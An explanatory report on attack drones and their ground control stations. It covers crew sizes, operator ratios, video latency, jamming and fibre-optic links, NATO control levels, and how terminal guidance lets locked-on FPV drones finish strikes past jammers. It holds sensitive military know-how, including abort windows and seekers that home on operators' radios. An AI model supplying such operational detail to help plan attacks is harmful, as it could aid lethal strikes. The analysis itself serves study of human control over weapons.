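# Single-operator control of attack drones: ground control stations, operator ratios and human control

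## Attack drones, ground control stations and the people who run them

An attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that strikes a target by releasing a munition or flying into it. Its crew command it and see what it sends back through a ground control station, which usually consists of a screen or goggles, hand controls, a radio and an antenna. Some stations fill a shelter on the back of a truck, while others fit in a rucksack. A station that one person can carry counts as mobile.

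Single-operator control means that one person at a ground control station runs the aircraft. With newer software, one person can direct several. Armed forces want this mainly because trained people are scarcer than drones, and the imbalance is largest in Ukraine. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million of one small type alone, and Ukrainian forces were using more than 200,000 a month. It attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to small drones. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who spent six months in a Ukrainian drone team, estimates in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that drones of all kinds cause 60 to 70 per cent. On either figure, drones now cause most of the casualties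 in that war, and the size of the crew determines how many people can check the target on video before the weapon hits it.

### The weapons, and where the human stands

The American MQ-9 Reaper, the familiar large attack drone, has a 20-metre wingspan, carries missiles and guided bombs, and returns to base after a mission. A loitering munition stays over an area until a target is chosen, then destroys itself by hitting it. The American Switchblade and the Turkish Kargu are loitering munitions.

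An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small drone that a pilot flies by hand using the live picture from its camera, usually seen through goggles. Jajcay's team used the common single-use kind, which has four propellers and a small explosive charge and costs about $500 a sortie. The pilot steers it straight into a vehicle, a dugout or a person. Other FPV drones scout or drop munitions, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Molloy calls FPV drones miniature loitering munitions, which are designed to linger over a target, but Jajcay says FPV drones cannot really linger, hover or fly slowly.

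Writers on these weapons describe the human role in an attack in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and striking. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person approves. A Reaper's missile, for example, stays under the wing until a crew member releases it. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An example is a warship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to override it.

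With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or is able to stop it. A possible example comes from an opinion paper on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. According to the paper, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation confirmed in May 2025 the operational use of FPV drones that leave a larger carrier drone and then identify, select and engage their own targets. The human was out of the loop if nobody could call those drones back, but the paper does not make clear whether anyone could.

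"In the loop" and "on the loop" sometimes describe control over flying rather than attacking, which causes much confusion. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed remotely piloted aircraft capabilities for the U.S. Air Force, spoke in Air & Space Forces Magazine of taking the man out of the loop and putting him on it. He meant that one pilot would oversee a fleet of small, largely autonomous drones, whereas today a pilot flies one aircraft. A human would still decide on air strikes, so Baker's pilot would still be in the loop for the use of force.

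### From the shelter to the goggles

The Reaper and its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, set the pattern for two-seat ground stations. The U.S. Air Force's 2008 fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper Unmanned Aircraft System*, lists a pilot and a sensor operator. Its *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) describes almost the same crew. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, an enlisted crew member operates the sensors and weapons, and a mission coordinator joins them "when required".

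A flight needs more than those two seats because it uses two ground control stations, an arrangement the Air Force calls remote split operations. A crew near the runway launches the aircraft over a direct radio link. A second crew, in the continental United States, then takes over by satellite and flies the mission, and the runway crew lands the aircraft.

Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, a lighter armed drone, is controlled from a station on a truck. A graphic in The Guardian's *Bayraktar TB2 drone* (2022) shows a shelter with an antenna mast that rises to 12 metres and a crew of three: a pilot, a payload operator who runs the camera and weapons, and a mission commander. The manufacturer Baykar's product page, *Bayraktar TB2*, lists consoles for the pilot, the payload operator and image exploitation (studying the pictures as they arrive). The aircraft taxis, takes off and lands automatically, so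 it has less need for a specialist crew at the runway. Crews also had reason to move the station forward, because without a satellite link the TB2 had to stay within 150 km of it, according to Péria-Peigné's *TB2 Bayraktar* (2023). The Guardian gives a longer communication range of up to 185 miles, or about 300 km. Baykar now also lists communication beyond line of sight.

Control equipment quickly shrank to what one soldier uses. Both sides in Ukraine began using FPV drones in late 2022, and within a year the drones were indispensable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the pilot's kit as a headset or goggles and a tablet. Ukrainian participants at a conference in Poland in late 2023 described spotters sending target messages to pilots over an encrypted messaging app, according to a write-up by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Other crews used tablet-based command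 software.

A station can be this small partly because an FPV drone does much less than a Reaper. It flies perhaps 10 km, so it needs no satellite link. Its camera faces forward and the drone is itself the weapon, so steering it also aims the camera and the charge. The flying and aiming that two people divide on a Reaper are therefore almost a single job.

"Mobile" needs qualifying, however. Watling (2025) points out in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that FPV pilots have to stay still while they fly, and that the enemy can detect and strike them. He also found that the equipment of the reconnaissance drone teams that find targets weighs up to 1.5 tonnes. Pilots therefore depend on equipment that is much harder to move than their own stations, which may fit in a rucksack.

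### Three ways to count an operator

A claim that a drone needs "one operator" can be true or badly misleading, depending on who is counted. The narrowest count includes only the people at the controls. A wider count also includes the launch team, which is everyone who must be near the aircraft to prepare and launch it. The widest includes the whole unit, with mechanics, intelligence analysts and the commanders who order the mission or authorise the strike.

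CSET's participants described one pilot per FPV drone, supported by a small team. RSI Europe, a company that trains FPV crews, puts the crew at three: the pilot, a navigator who also leads, and an explosives engineer who prepares the drone. Using a second drone to relay the radio signal requires a relay pilot, and moving around requires a driver, which can bring the crew to five. RSI Europe has some commercial interest in large crews, but a Ukrainian section commander in Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* also gives the basic team as three: a pilot, a spotter and a technician.

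Job titles are a poor guide when counting the members of these crews. Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025) describes a Ukrainian unit in which the "spotter" fits the munition to the drone, while elsewhere a spotter watches for targets.

Even a count of five leaves out the people who find the target. RSI Europe adds at least one reconnaissance drone team of two or three, and an officer at the command post who coordinates the strike with artillery and other fire. That comes to between five and eight people in the field for one FPV drone in the air. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article that ran in The Straits Times, gives a similar number. It says even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. According to RSI Europe's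 analyst, until swarm software matures, flying six drones at once will take six complete teams, plus someone to coordinate them.

The gap between the counts is far wider for the Reaper. The standard unit of work is the combat air patrol, which keeps an aircraft over one area around the clock. Zenko's *The Coming Future of Autonomous Drones* put the staffing of a Predator or Reaper patrol in 2012 at 168 to 190 people. About 30 per cent belonged to the remote element that flies the mission and another 30 per cent to the launch and recovery element, with maintenance and administrative staff in both. The remaining 40 per cent handled the video and signals intelligence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the total at about 170.

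Few of these people operate the controls. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* reproduced staffing charts from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which show 76 maintainers and 52 analysts for each Predator patrol. Pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 per cent. By Zenko's totals, that is fewer than thirty people, who take turns in two seats day and night and also staff the launch site. The numbers are old, and the Air Force has since retired the Predator, so they are useful for little more than the order of magnitude.

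Before a patrol starts, a joint combatant commander has to issue an authorisation order, which then goes down to the squadron, according to Clausen's Air Force article *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*. The order sets up the mission but does not approve any particular target. Clausen counts more than 30 career fields behind the patrols, including weather forecasting.

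| System | People at the controls | Launch team | Whole unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | 2, plus a mission coordinator when required | A separate launch and recovery element, roughly 50 to 57 people per patrol with its maintainers | 168 to 190 per round-the-clock patrol (2012) |
| Bayraktar TB2 | 2, plus a mission commander in the same shelter | No figure from Baykar; take-off and landing are automatic | No figure from Baykar |
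| Ukrainian FPV drone | 1 | 3 to 5, pilot included | 5 to 8 with a reconnaissance team, plus the command post |

People who argue for smaller crews often compare the operators of one system with the whole staff of another. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary by Richard Drake for the London defence institute RUSI, sets the one operator of a cheap Ukrainian drone against the 150 to 200 people that an older system can require "to man each one". But the larger number looks like the staffing of a patrol, which generally takes four aircraft, three in the theatre and one at home for training. Divided among four aircraft, the Reaper's staffing comes to something like 42 to 48 people each. Those people keep watch over an area 24 hours a day, while an FPV crew flies a short one-way trip. A like-for-like count of the people at the controls is two for the Reaper and one for the FPV drone.

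The operator ratio expresses such comparisons as people to drones, so 1:10 means one person for ten drones. From here on, it counts only people whose own inputs steer the aircraft, point its sensors or release its weapon. The Reaper and the TB2 therefore have a ratio of 2:1, and an FPV drone has a ratio of 1:1. The ratio excludes a navigator who talks the pilot towards a target, even if the strike depends on the navigator. This count is useful for asking how many drones a person can handle, because the limit is the attention of the person giving the commands. Including mechanics would change the ratio without changing that person's workload.

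Pressure to lower the ratio of operators to aircraft predates the war in Ukraine. In 2012 the Defense Science Board proposed that one operator could manage several aircraft if computers handled take-off, landing and navigation between waypoints, while a person kept critical decisions such as weapons release. Manufacturers now sell versions of this idea. Defence Blog's *Israel’s Aeronautics solves the operator shortage problem* reports that Aeronautics, an Israeli manufacturer, announced in June 2026 that one operator had run "numerous" Orbiter drones from a single station.

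Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, cite the engineer John Senders, who argued that the operator-to-drone ratio becomes irrelevant once one treats the whole team as a single flexible system. This is a fair point about surveillance, where the output is coverage and it hardly matters who produces it. It is less convincing for a strike, where it matters whether a particular person looked at the target and had time to think about it.

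### What a second person adds

Attack drones have crews partly because the pilot needs help. The FPV drones that Jajcay's team flew had no compass, satellite positioning or inertial navigation. The pilot, whose goggles blocked any view of the surroundings, navigated by knowing the ground and listening to a navigator, who usually had the drone's video and pictures from reconnaissance aircraft tracking the target. Another crew member, the engineer, has to mount the explosive. When the crew works from a fixed position, this is often its most dangerous job, because the engineer must leave cover to do it. RSI Europe accepts that a team can manage with fewer people, but expects it to work more slowly and make more mistakes.

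The other contribution is a second judgement about the target. Artillery has long worked this way. A qualified observer identifies the target, checks it against the rules of engagement and calls for fire, and the gun crew shoots without choosing the target. According to The Cove's paper, an FPV drone operator does both jobs alone, finding the target in a flat, low-resolution picture, deciding whether to strike and hitting it, sometimes within seconds. On this argument, there is no second trained person to check the target, and so no record of who gave permission.

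The paper's main evidence comes from United Nations monitors, who documented FPV strikes on cyclists, buses and ambulances by pilots who could see what they were hitting. This supports the paper's argument less than intended, because the UN assessed that some of those attacks may have been deliberate, and a second crew member under the same orders would not have prevented a deliberate attack. The stronger cases are those in which a pilot whose drone was running out of battery could not find the assigned target and attacked whatever else was in view. A colleague with the authority to veto the strike might well have prevented these attacks.

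Pilots in Ukraine do not usually work alone either. Higher command requested the sorties that Jajcay's team flew, and a navigator was involved throughout. In good conditions, the hit came about 15 minutes after the request. Another weapon had already struck most of the targets. Some Ukrainian units go further and deliberately keep the artillery model, in which a reconnaissance operator reports a target to a duty officer, who authorises it and sends a separate FPV pilot. The Cove article considers this the right model but also an exception, and says it breaks down when the tempo rises or an unplanned target appears. The picture of one soldier deciding alone is most accurate where an army issues controllers without building a team around them.

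But a two-person crew does not guarantee that both people judge the target for themselves. RSI Europe's analyst describes a navigator guiding the pilot to a spot "to the right of that tree", and says the pilot may never see the target directly and has to trust the navigator. In that case, only the navigator identifies the target. The two can check each other only if both see the target and either is free to call off the strike. The Reaper's two-seat arrangement at least makes this possible, since the pilot and sensor operator work side by side on the same aircraft.

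Extra people also add work, because they must talk to each other. Porat and colleagues compared single operators with teams running the same number of uncrewed vehicles in simulated missions, using experienced military operators. Teams generally did better, but single operators had the edge when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because they had nobody to coordinate with. The missions involved surveillance and reconnaissance, so the study is relevant to workload but provides little evidence about whether a second person would have stopped a bad strike.

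## How a mobile ground control station works

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions. They found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having an operator who watches through a two-way data link, authorises the strike and can call it off. Human control over such a weapon therefore depends on what the ground control station shows the operator, how delayed that information is and whether the link stays connected.

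Kargu is a useful example because its Turkish manufacturer, STM, publishes figures for both the drone and the station. STM's 2026 brochure, *KARGU*, describes the system as an attack drone and a "Mobile Ground Control Station" and lists the system as "Operable by single personnel". The drone weighs up to 7 kg, takes off vertically and can fly for up to 30 minutes. It carries an infrared camera and a daylight camera with 10× zoom. It cruises at 72 km/h and attacks at up to 150 km/h.

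### The parts of the station

The display is a rugged touchscreen that the operator also uses for control. STM does not list a joystick for Kargu, but its older brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems* lists a joystick and a 10.1-inch touchscreen for Boyga, a sister drone that drops mortar rounds. A touchscreen is good for picking a point on a map or an object in the picture, while a joystick is better for continuous steering.

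The mission software behind the display plans the route, draws the map and reports on the aircraft. The most detailed public account of what this software should do is NATO's *STANAG 4586 (Ed. 3), Standardization Agreement* (2012), which covers common interfaces for drones. STM's brochures do not mention the standard, so it is a guide to stations in general, not to Kargu's own software.

Under the standard, the operator can upload a mission plan and edit it during the flight. The station grades alerts by urgency. Warnings call for immediate action, cautions call for immediate awareness, and advisories can wait. The station also hides most technical detail until the operator opens it. In NATO's example, an engine light flashes, and the operator clicks on it to open a window with the engine readings. Any control that releases a weapon needs a clear label and a safety interlock to prevent accidental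 release.

The radio and antenna determine how far away the operator can control the drone. Kargu's range is 6.5 km with the station's own antenna and 10 km with an external one. The longer range more than doubles the area the operator can cover. STM gives no data rate for Kargu. Boyga's link operates in the S band (roughly 2 to 4 GHz), carries up to 5 megabits a second and uses AES-256 encryption. Encryption stops an outsider from watching the video or forging commands, but an enemy can still jam the signal or locate its source.

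Kargu's station runs for two hours, enough for four full 30-minute flights back to back, so the drone's battery is the tighter limit. At cruising speed, flying 10 km takes a little over 8 minutes each way, which leaves about 13 minutes over the area if the drone must be able to return. STM rates Kargu for winds of up to 10 metres a second, half its cruising speed. Flying out against such a wind and back with it leaves less than 8 minutes. Distance and wind therefore limit how long the operator can study a target before having to strike or turn back.

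### One command up, one picture down

An operator can direct the drone by tapping a destination on the map. In the architecture that NATO describes, the station's core software turns the tap into a standard message that identifies the sender and the aircraft. A second piece of software, the vehicle specific module, translates the message into the format that aircraft uses. The ground radio transmits it, the drone's radio receives it, and the autopilot changes course. The station can request an acknowledgement, but this confirms only that the message arrived, so the operator has to watch the map or the video to see whether the aircraft is following the command.

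A command message in the NATO format holds at most 528 bytes, but video needs far more data. Boyga's camera records 1920 by 1080 pixels. At an assumed 30 frames a second and 24 bits per pixel, uncompressed video would take about 1,500 megabits a second, 300 times what its link can carry. Software on the drone therefore has to compress the video, mostly by sending only what has changed since earlier frames. The station receives the compressed frames by radio, decodes them and shows them on the screen.

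The operator sees video, a map, and readings such as battery charge and link quality. The video shows only what the camera is pointing at, and zooming in on a person cuts the surrounding street out of view. Compression can blur the details that distinguish a rifle from a tool. The map shows the position the drone has calculated for itself. If an enemy feeds the drone false satellite-navigation signals, its marker on the map may be in the wrong place even though the video remains clear.

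### What the autopilot has taken over

A multi-rotor drone needs constant adjustments to the speed of each motor to stay level. A flight computer makes these adjustments many times a second, faster than any pilot could, using sensors that measure the drone's tilt and rotation. Even a hand-flown FPV drone has this automation.

Kargu's autopilot also navigates, normally by satellite positioning, though STM lists the drone as able to operate without it. The company's KERKES software estimates a drone's location by recognising landmarks in the camera picture. Kargu can also abort a mission and return home, and it has a sensor for precise landing.

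The autopilot makes all these corrections on board, so delay on the radio link does not affect them. The operator deals mostly with the camera and the target. Steve Gitlin of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, described the same arrangement in a 2020 interview that Bode and Watts quote. He said the operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. A Reaper needs both a pilot and a sensor operator, but Kargu needs only one operator because its autopilot does most of the pilot's job.

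How much of the work a ground control station does depends on the method of control. In hand flying, the operator steers continuously and can hardly look away. STM's *Kamikaze Drone KarguFPV* describes a hand-flown drone the company sells, a 3.65 kg aircraft that sends live video to goggles, reaches 160 km/h and flies for 20 minutes with its munition.

In waypoint control, the operator sets points and the drone flies between them. The Polish Warmate, a loitering munition in Bode and Watts' study, has an automatic mode that follows a set route and another that circles an area. It can also fly straight in the direction the camera faces, or descend in a slow dive while the operator selects a target. One flight may use several of these modes. NATO's definition of waypoint control covers weapons and sensors as well as the aircraft, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether a person fires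 the weapon by hand.

Control by assigning tasks goes further, with the operator specifying activities and the conditions for them, such as doing something after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9. Under the NATO standard, the aircraft replies with the conditions it can meet, then reports as it carries out the tasks. If circumstances change so that it will perform an activity it had ruled out, it must report that too. But the sequence has no step at which the aircraft waits for the operator to agree, which would matter far more for an attack than for taking photographs.

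A highly automated flight can still end in a manual attack. STM's brochure describes Kargu's navigation as fully autonomous and the strike as "fully performed by the operator".

### How old the picture is

At its top attack speed of 150 km/h, Kargu covers about 42 metres a second. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the screen, the drone is about 10 metres ahead of its position on the screen. STM publishes no delay for Kargu, so the quarter-second is an assumption. Measurements on other equipment show that it is reasonable, if slightly pessimistic.

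"Glass-to-glass" latency is the time video takes to get from the camera sensor to the screen. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) notes that the camera's frame rate and the encoding and decoding of the video can add significantly to it, so video can lag even on a fast network. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) measured 48 milliseconds with an FPV camera and goggles. *AirSwarm* (2025) found an average video delay of about 175 milliseconds for a small Wi-Fi drone hovering 10 metres from its controller, while commands to the drone took about 26 milliseconds. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reported an average of 202 milliseconds for video from a remotely driven road vehicle.

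| Equipment | Video delay | Distance flown at 150 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| FPV camera and goggles (*Embodied Flight with a Drone*) | 48 ms | 2 m |
| Small Wi-Fi drone (*AirSwarm*) | 175 ms | 7 m |
| Road vehicle over 5G (*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*) | 202 ms | 8 m |
| Assumed for Kargu | 250 ms | 10 m |

A drone diving straight at a parked vehicle will still hit it, because the delay makes the vehicle look further away but doesn't shift it sideways. A vehicle crossing the view at 54 km/h is harder to hit because it is nearly 4 metres ahead of where the screen shows it.

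Delay also limits the operator's ability to abort an attack. *ExtremControl* (2026), a study of remotely controlled humanoid robots, puts human reaction time at about 200 milliseconds. With the assumed video delay and the 26 milliseconds for a command, the total is almost half a second, in which the drone flies about 20 metres. If a child runs in front of the target when the drone is less than 20 metres away, the operator cannot respond in time. The real distance is probably longer, because recognising a child and deciding to abort take longer than a simple reaction.

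Delay most affects tasks that need quick corrections. In *ExtremControl*, adding delay cut operators' success at returning ping-pong balls from 80 to 20 per cent, but raised the time to stack cubes only from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. The tests used robots and only ten trials per task, but the pattern should carry over to drones. Flying by hand at 150 km/h is similar to returning the balls, while setting waypoints is closer to stacking cubes. The 5G researchers considered their system safe for driving only below 20 km/h.

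Terminal guidance avoids much of the problem because, once the operator has chosen a target, onboard software keeps the drone pointed at it without waiting for the radio link. Kargu has optical target tracking, and KarguFPV can make its final dive using computer vision. This improves the aim, but an order to abort still takes just as long to arrive.

### Levels of control and handover

Control of a drone can pass from one station to another during a flight. STANAG 4586 is meant to let one country's station work with another's aircraft, and it defines five levels of access.

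| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's pictures or sensor data indirectly, through another system |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft in flight, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

In the 2012 edition, the levels are independent of one another, although their numbering suggests increasing power. NATO defines "payload" to include weapons, sensors and pamphlets, so releasing a weapon belongs to Level 3. A station with only Level 4 can fly an armed drone but cannot fire its weapons. This separation works for an aircraft that drops bombs but fits a loitering munition poorly, because whoever steers the final dive is also aiming the weapon. NATO's later guidance keeps the five levels but describes the fifth as Level 4 plus launch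 and recovery.

To take over a drone, a second station sends a request that specifies the aircraft, the level requested, and whether the request is for control or only monitoring. The first station can then give up control. The second can also assert an override, which succeeds unless the first station is asserting one too. If the drone has a single directional antenna, the stations must also coordinate switching the data link from one to the other.

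Two stations can share a drone, with one flying it and the other controlling the camera or weapon, but they cannot both control the same payload at once. The station flying the aircraft has priority and can take back control of the payload by requesting it.

These messages transfer control of a drone but not what the previous operator knew. A new operator may take over a drone that is already circling a house without having seen why the previous operator thought the house was a target. That explanation has to be sent separately, by voice or text. The standard also does not set a skill level for the person taking over, and neither does a later edition (NATO, 2017).

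### Terrain, jamming and cable

Radio signals of this kind travel in nearly straight lines, so hills and buildings block them. A drone at altitude usually has a clear path to the station, but it may lose that path as it dives behind a ridge or a row of houses. The video is therefore most likely to break up in the last seconds before impact, when the operator most needs it.

Jamming blocks a radio signal with noise, and its effect depends on which receiver it reaches. If it reaches the drone's command receiver, the operator may still see the target but be unable to call off the attack. Jamming the station's receiver cuts off the video, though the drone can still receive orders. Jamming satellite navigation leaves both links working but can leave the drone unable to determine its position. KarguFPV has two separate data links as a safeguard, and under the NATO standard the operator chooses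 before take-off what a drone should do if it loses contact.

A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone replaces the radio link. In *New Capability for KarguFPV* (2025), STM announced successful field trials of such a cable, which lets the drone fly without radio or satellite signals. These cables are already routine in Ukraine, where Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that cable-guided models make up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The drone must carry the spool, and the fibre can snag or break. But the cable can keep the picture intact behind a hill and until impact, which gives the operator a better chance of seeing what the drone is about to hit.

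### The operator as a target

Every radio command also reveals the position of the antenna that sent it. STM sells a seeker for Kargu that detects and tracks radio transmissions, and lists FPV drone controllers among its targets, alongside air defences and jamming equipment. The seeker only receives signals, so it gives the person holding the controller no warning. An operator at one mobile ground control station can therefore use Kargu to attack another station. STM says a human remains in the loop for the attack itself. The operator has to use the camera picture to identify who is transmitting, because the radio signal shows only that someone is.

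Flying a drone by hand probably exposes the operator more than waypoint control does, because it requires more frequent radio transmissions. The drone in *Embodied Flight with a Drone* exchanged packets with its controller 30 times a second, whereas a drone on a set route needs few commands. A control cable avoids these transmissions, and an external antenna can put some distance between the transmitter and the operator.

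Moving operators out of the enemy's reach protects them more thoroughly. The Lithuanian report *„Kovoti bus galima ir iš biuro“* ("It will be possible to fight even from an office"; 15min, 2026) links this change to the growing danger to Ukrainian drone operators. The Ukrainian company Wild Hornets relays video and commands over long distances between an upgraded ground control station and its Sting interceptor, a drone that destroys other drones. A soldier used this system to shoot down two Russian drones 500 km away, according to *'Incredible record'* (Moroziuk, 2026). Ukraine's defence minister said in April 2026 that more than ten manufacturers had built remote control into their interceptors (Pakhnyuk, 2026, *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*).

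Wild Hornets also announced a flight controlled from 2,000 km away, but accounts differ on where the operator was. Moroziuk and Pakhnyuk put the operator in northern Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says drone operators can down targets from thousands of kilometres away* puts the drone in northern Ukraine and the pilot abroad. The Straits Times' version is more likely, because the pilot, Ukrainian member of parliament Maryan Zablotskiy, described the flight himself.

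Distance adds little delay. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through optical fibre, and a drone flying at 150 km/h moves less than half a metre in that time. Network equipment and video processing usually add more delay.

Operators can also control drones that attack ground targets from long distances. In *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, Farrell (2026) describes a Ukrainian regiment preparing the Zozulia, a petrol-engined attack drone. Its operator can fly it by satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine, but the launch crew still has to go out into the field. Farrell saw the crew assembling the aircraft at night by the red light of their headlamps.

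## What the operator decides in a single strike

A strike by one person with one drone (1:1) goes through the same nine steps whether the operator sits in a trench or in an office 500 km away. The table lists them for a human-in-the-loop weapon such as Kargu, with optional software that recognises targets and steers the last part of the flight.

| Step | What the operator does | What software does | Can the operator still reverse it? |
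|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Sets the route and orders take-off | Takes off and keeps the drone stable | Yes, Kargu can come back and land |
| Transit | Watches the map and video, changes the route if necessary | Flies from waypoint to waypoint | Yes |
| Search | Chooses where to look and points the camera | Holds the drone and the picture steady | Yes, while the battery lasts |
| Detection | Notices an object, or looks at one the software has flagged | May flag objects | Yes |
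| Identification | Decides what the object is and whether it is the intended target | May suggest a label, such as "truck" | Yes |
| Target approval | Permits the attack on that target | Nothing | Yes, if the link works and the drone can abort |
| Final approach | Steers by hand, or watches the software steer | Keeps the drone pointed at the target | Only while the link works, and not in the last moments |
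| Abort or impact | Calls off the attack or lets it run | Breaks off, or sets off the warhead | After an abort, yes; after impact, no |
| Damage check | Looks at the target through another drone | May help to recognise what is left | No, the only choice is whether to strike again |

STM's figures for Kargu give a rough timetable for these steps. The operator needs less than a minute to prepare the drone. At a distance of 10 km, the operator then has about 13 minutes to find, identify and approve a target if Kargu must be able to return, and nearly 22 minutes if it will not return. A final run of 500 m at 150 km/h takes 12 seconds, which leaves the operator only that long to reconsider.

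These are best cases, because the 30 minutes STM gives is a maximum flight time. The version with a radio seeker flies for only 25 minutes, which leaves about 8 minutes to search at a distance of 10 km if the drone must return.

A Kargu 10 km away needs 8 minutes and 20 seconds to fly home, so it has to turn back within 21 minutes and 40 seconds of take-off. Until then, the operator can call off the attack and lose only time. After that, the drone will probably be lost even if the attack is called off, so the operator has a reason to hit something with it. The pilot of a single-use FPV drone has that reason from take-off, which may help to explain why pilots whose batteries were running out attacked substitute targets.

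### Finding a target and approving it

Mistakes in the early steps have minor consequences. If the operator enters a wrong waypoint, the drone wastes a few minutes and the operator enters the correct one.

On some missions, other people choose the target long before take-off. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar's study for the Washington think tank CSIS, includes an account from an operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries. Before a mission, he receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he does not know. He then flies the last part largely by hand, against a target more than 1,250 km away. He often has no video, and then he can't check whether the analysts were right.

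A Kargu operator is more likely to find and identify the target in the drone's own video. Software can now help with both detection (noticing that something is there) and identification (working out what it is). CSIS reports that target recognition on Ukrainian drones used to work at about 300 m and now works at an average of 1 km in combat, or 2 km in ideal conditions. Kargu flies 1 km in 24 seconds at its top attack speed, so the software can give the operator a little more time as well as suggest a target.

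ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition system in Bondar's study, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, but it would label both a truck carrying shells and a truck carrying flour as "truck". To tell them apart, the operator needs to know the place and what the vehicle has been doing, and often gets this information from a reconnaissance team. The Institute for the Study of War likewise found in 2025 that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify the target.

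Human operators can also misidentify targets. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, which fool people as well as algorithms. CSIS argues that software can pick up small differences that a tired observer would miss. This is plausible for a tank under a net but much less so for a man in a field, because telling whether he is a soldier, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender may depend on what he does next.

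With a guidance module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot identifies a vehicle in the video and flips one switch to approve it as the target. A red square appears around the vehicle and the software takes over the flying. Because the same switch approves the target and hands over the controls, any second check has to happen before the pilot flips it.

### How terminal guidance works

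In terminal guidance, which CSIS calls last-mile navigation, the software looks for the marked object in each new camera frame and corrects the drone's course towards it. The Fourth Law's module uses one algorithm to follow the target and another to fly the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The module costs $50 to $100, compared with about $500 for an FPV sortie.

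Once the drone has locked on to a target, guidance happens on board, so the attack can continue after the radio link fails. This is the main appeal of lock-on in Ukraine. Portable jammers around valuable equipment typically block signals within 200 to 300 m, and they used to cut off many drones just before impact. A drone that has locked on from further away no longer needs the signal when it comes within the jammer's range.

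At 150 km/h, a drone crosses the last 200 to 300 m in 5 to 7 seconds. If jamming cuts the control link during those seconds, the operator cannot call off the attack, even if a civilian walks into view. The operator may not even see the civilian, because the jamming may also cut the video.

Even without jamming, signal delay can leave the operator less time to abort. Bondar's interviewees mentioned delays of two to three seconds, around ten times the quarter-second assumed earlier for Kargu. A drone at Kargu's top attack speed covers 83 to 125 m in that time.

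Even with an intact link, the operator does not always have full control. VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine, lets the pilot adjust the drone's aim slightly after lock-on, for example towards the thinner armour on a tank. Adjusting the aim gives the operator much less control than being able to stop the attack. STM does list a mission abort for its Kargu drone.

The damage check normally needs a second aircraft. A loitering munition or FPV drone destroys its camera when it hits, so its video doesn't show the result. Without another drone overhead, the crew may not know whether they hit the vehicle, missed it or hit someone standing next to it.

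### How much it improves the hit rate

In Bondar's interviews, frontline operators said that most small FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. The study's summary gives a slightly wider range for drones without autonomous navigation and a far higher rate for drones with it.

| How the drone reaches the target | Success rate (CSIS) | Average number of drones per success |
|---|---|---|
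| By hand, typical mission | 10–20% | 5 to 10 |
| By hand, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

The last column is one divided by the success rate. Its values roughly match CSIS's report that units can often use one or two drones on a target where they once used eight or nine.

The figure of 70 to 80 per cent is probably optimistic. It rests largely on interviews, some with companies that sell the software, and nobody had the same pilots attack similar targets with and without it. "Success" is also loosely defined. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which usually means hitting the tank or trench somewhere, but not necessarily where it would do most damage.

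The benefit also depends heavily on the pilot's skill. On these figures, guidance makes a typical mission 3.5 to 8 times as likely to succeed, but a highly skilled pilot's mission only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in between half an hour and a day. An army short of good pilots therefore gains the most, and it also ends up with many more people approving strikes after very little training.

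Terminal guidance was still rare when Bondar was writing. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, 10,000 were AI-enhanced. According to Trench Art, which covers the war, AI targeting became widespread on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and largely solved the jamming problem that had frustrated Jajcay's team. A Ukrainian pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) described hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away, and said his unit could not have done it without the guidance.

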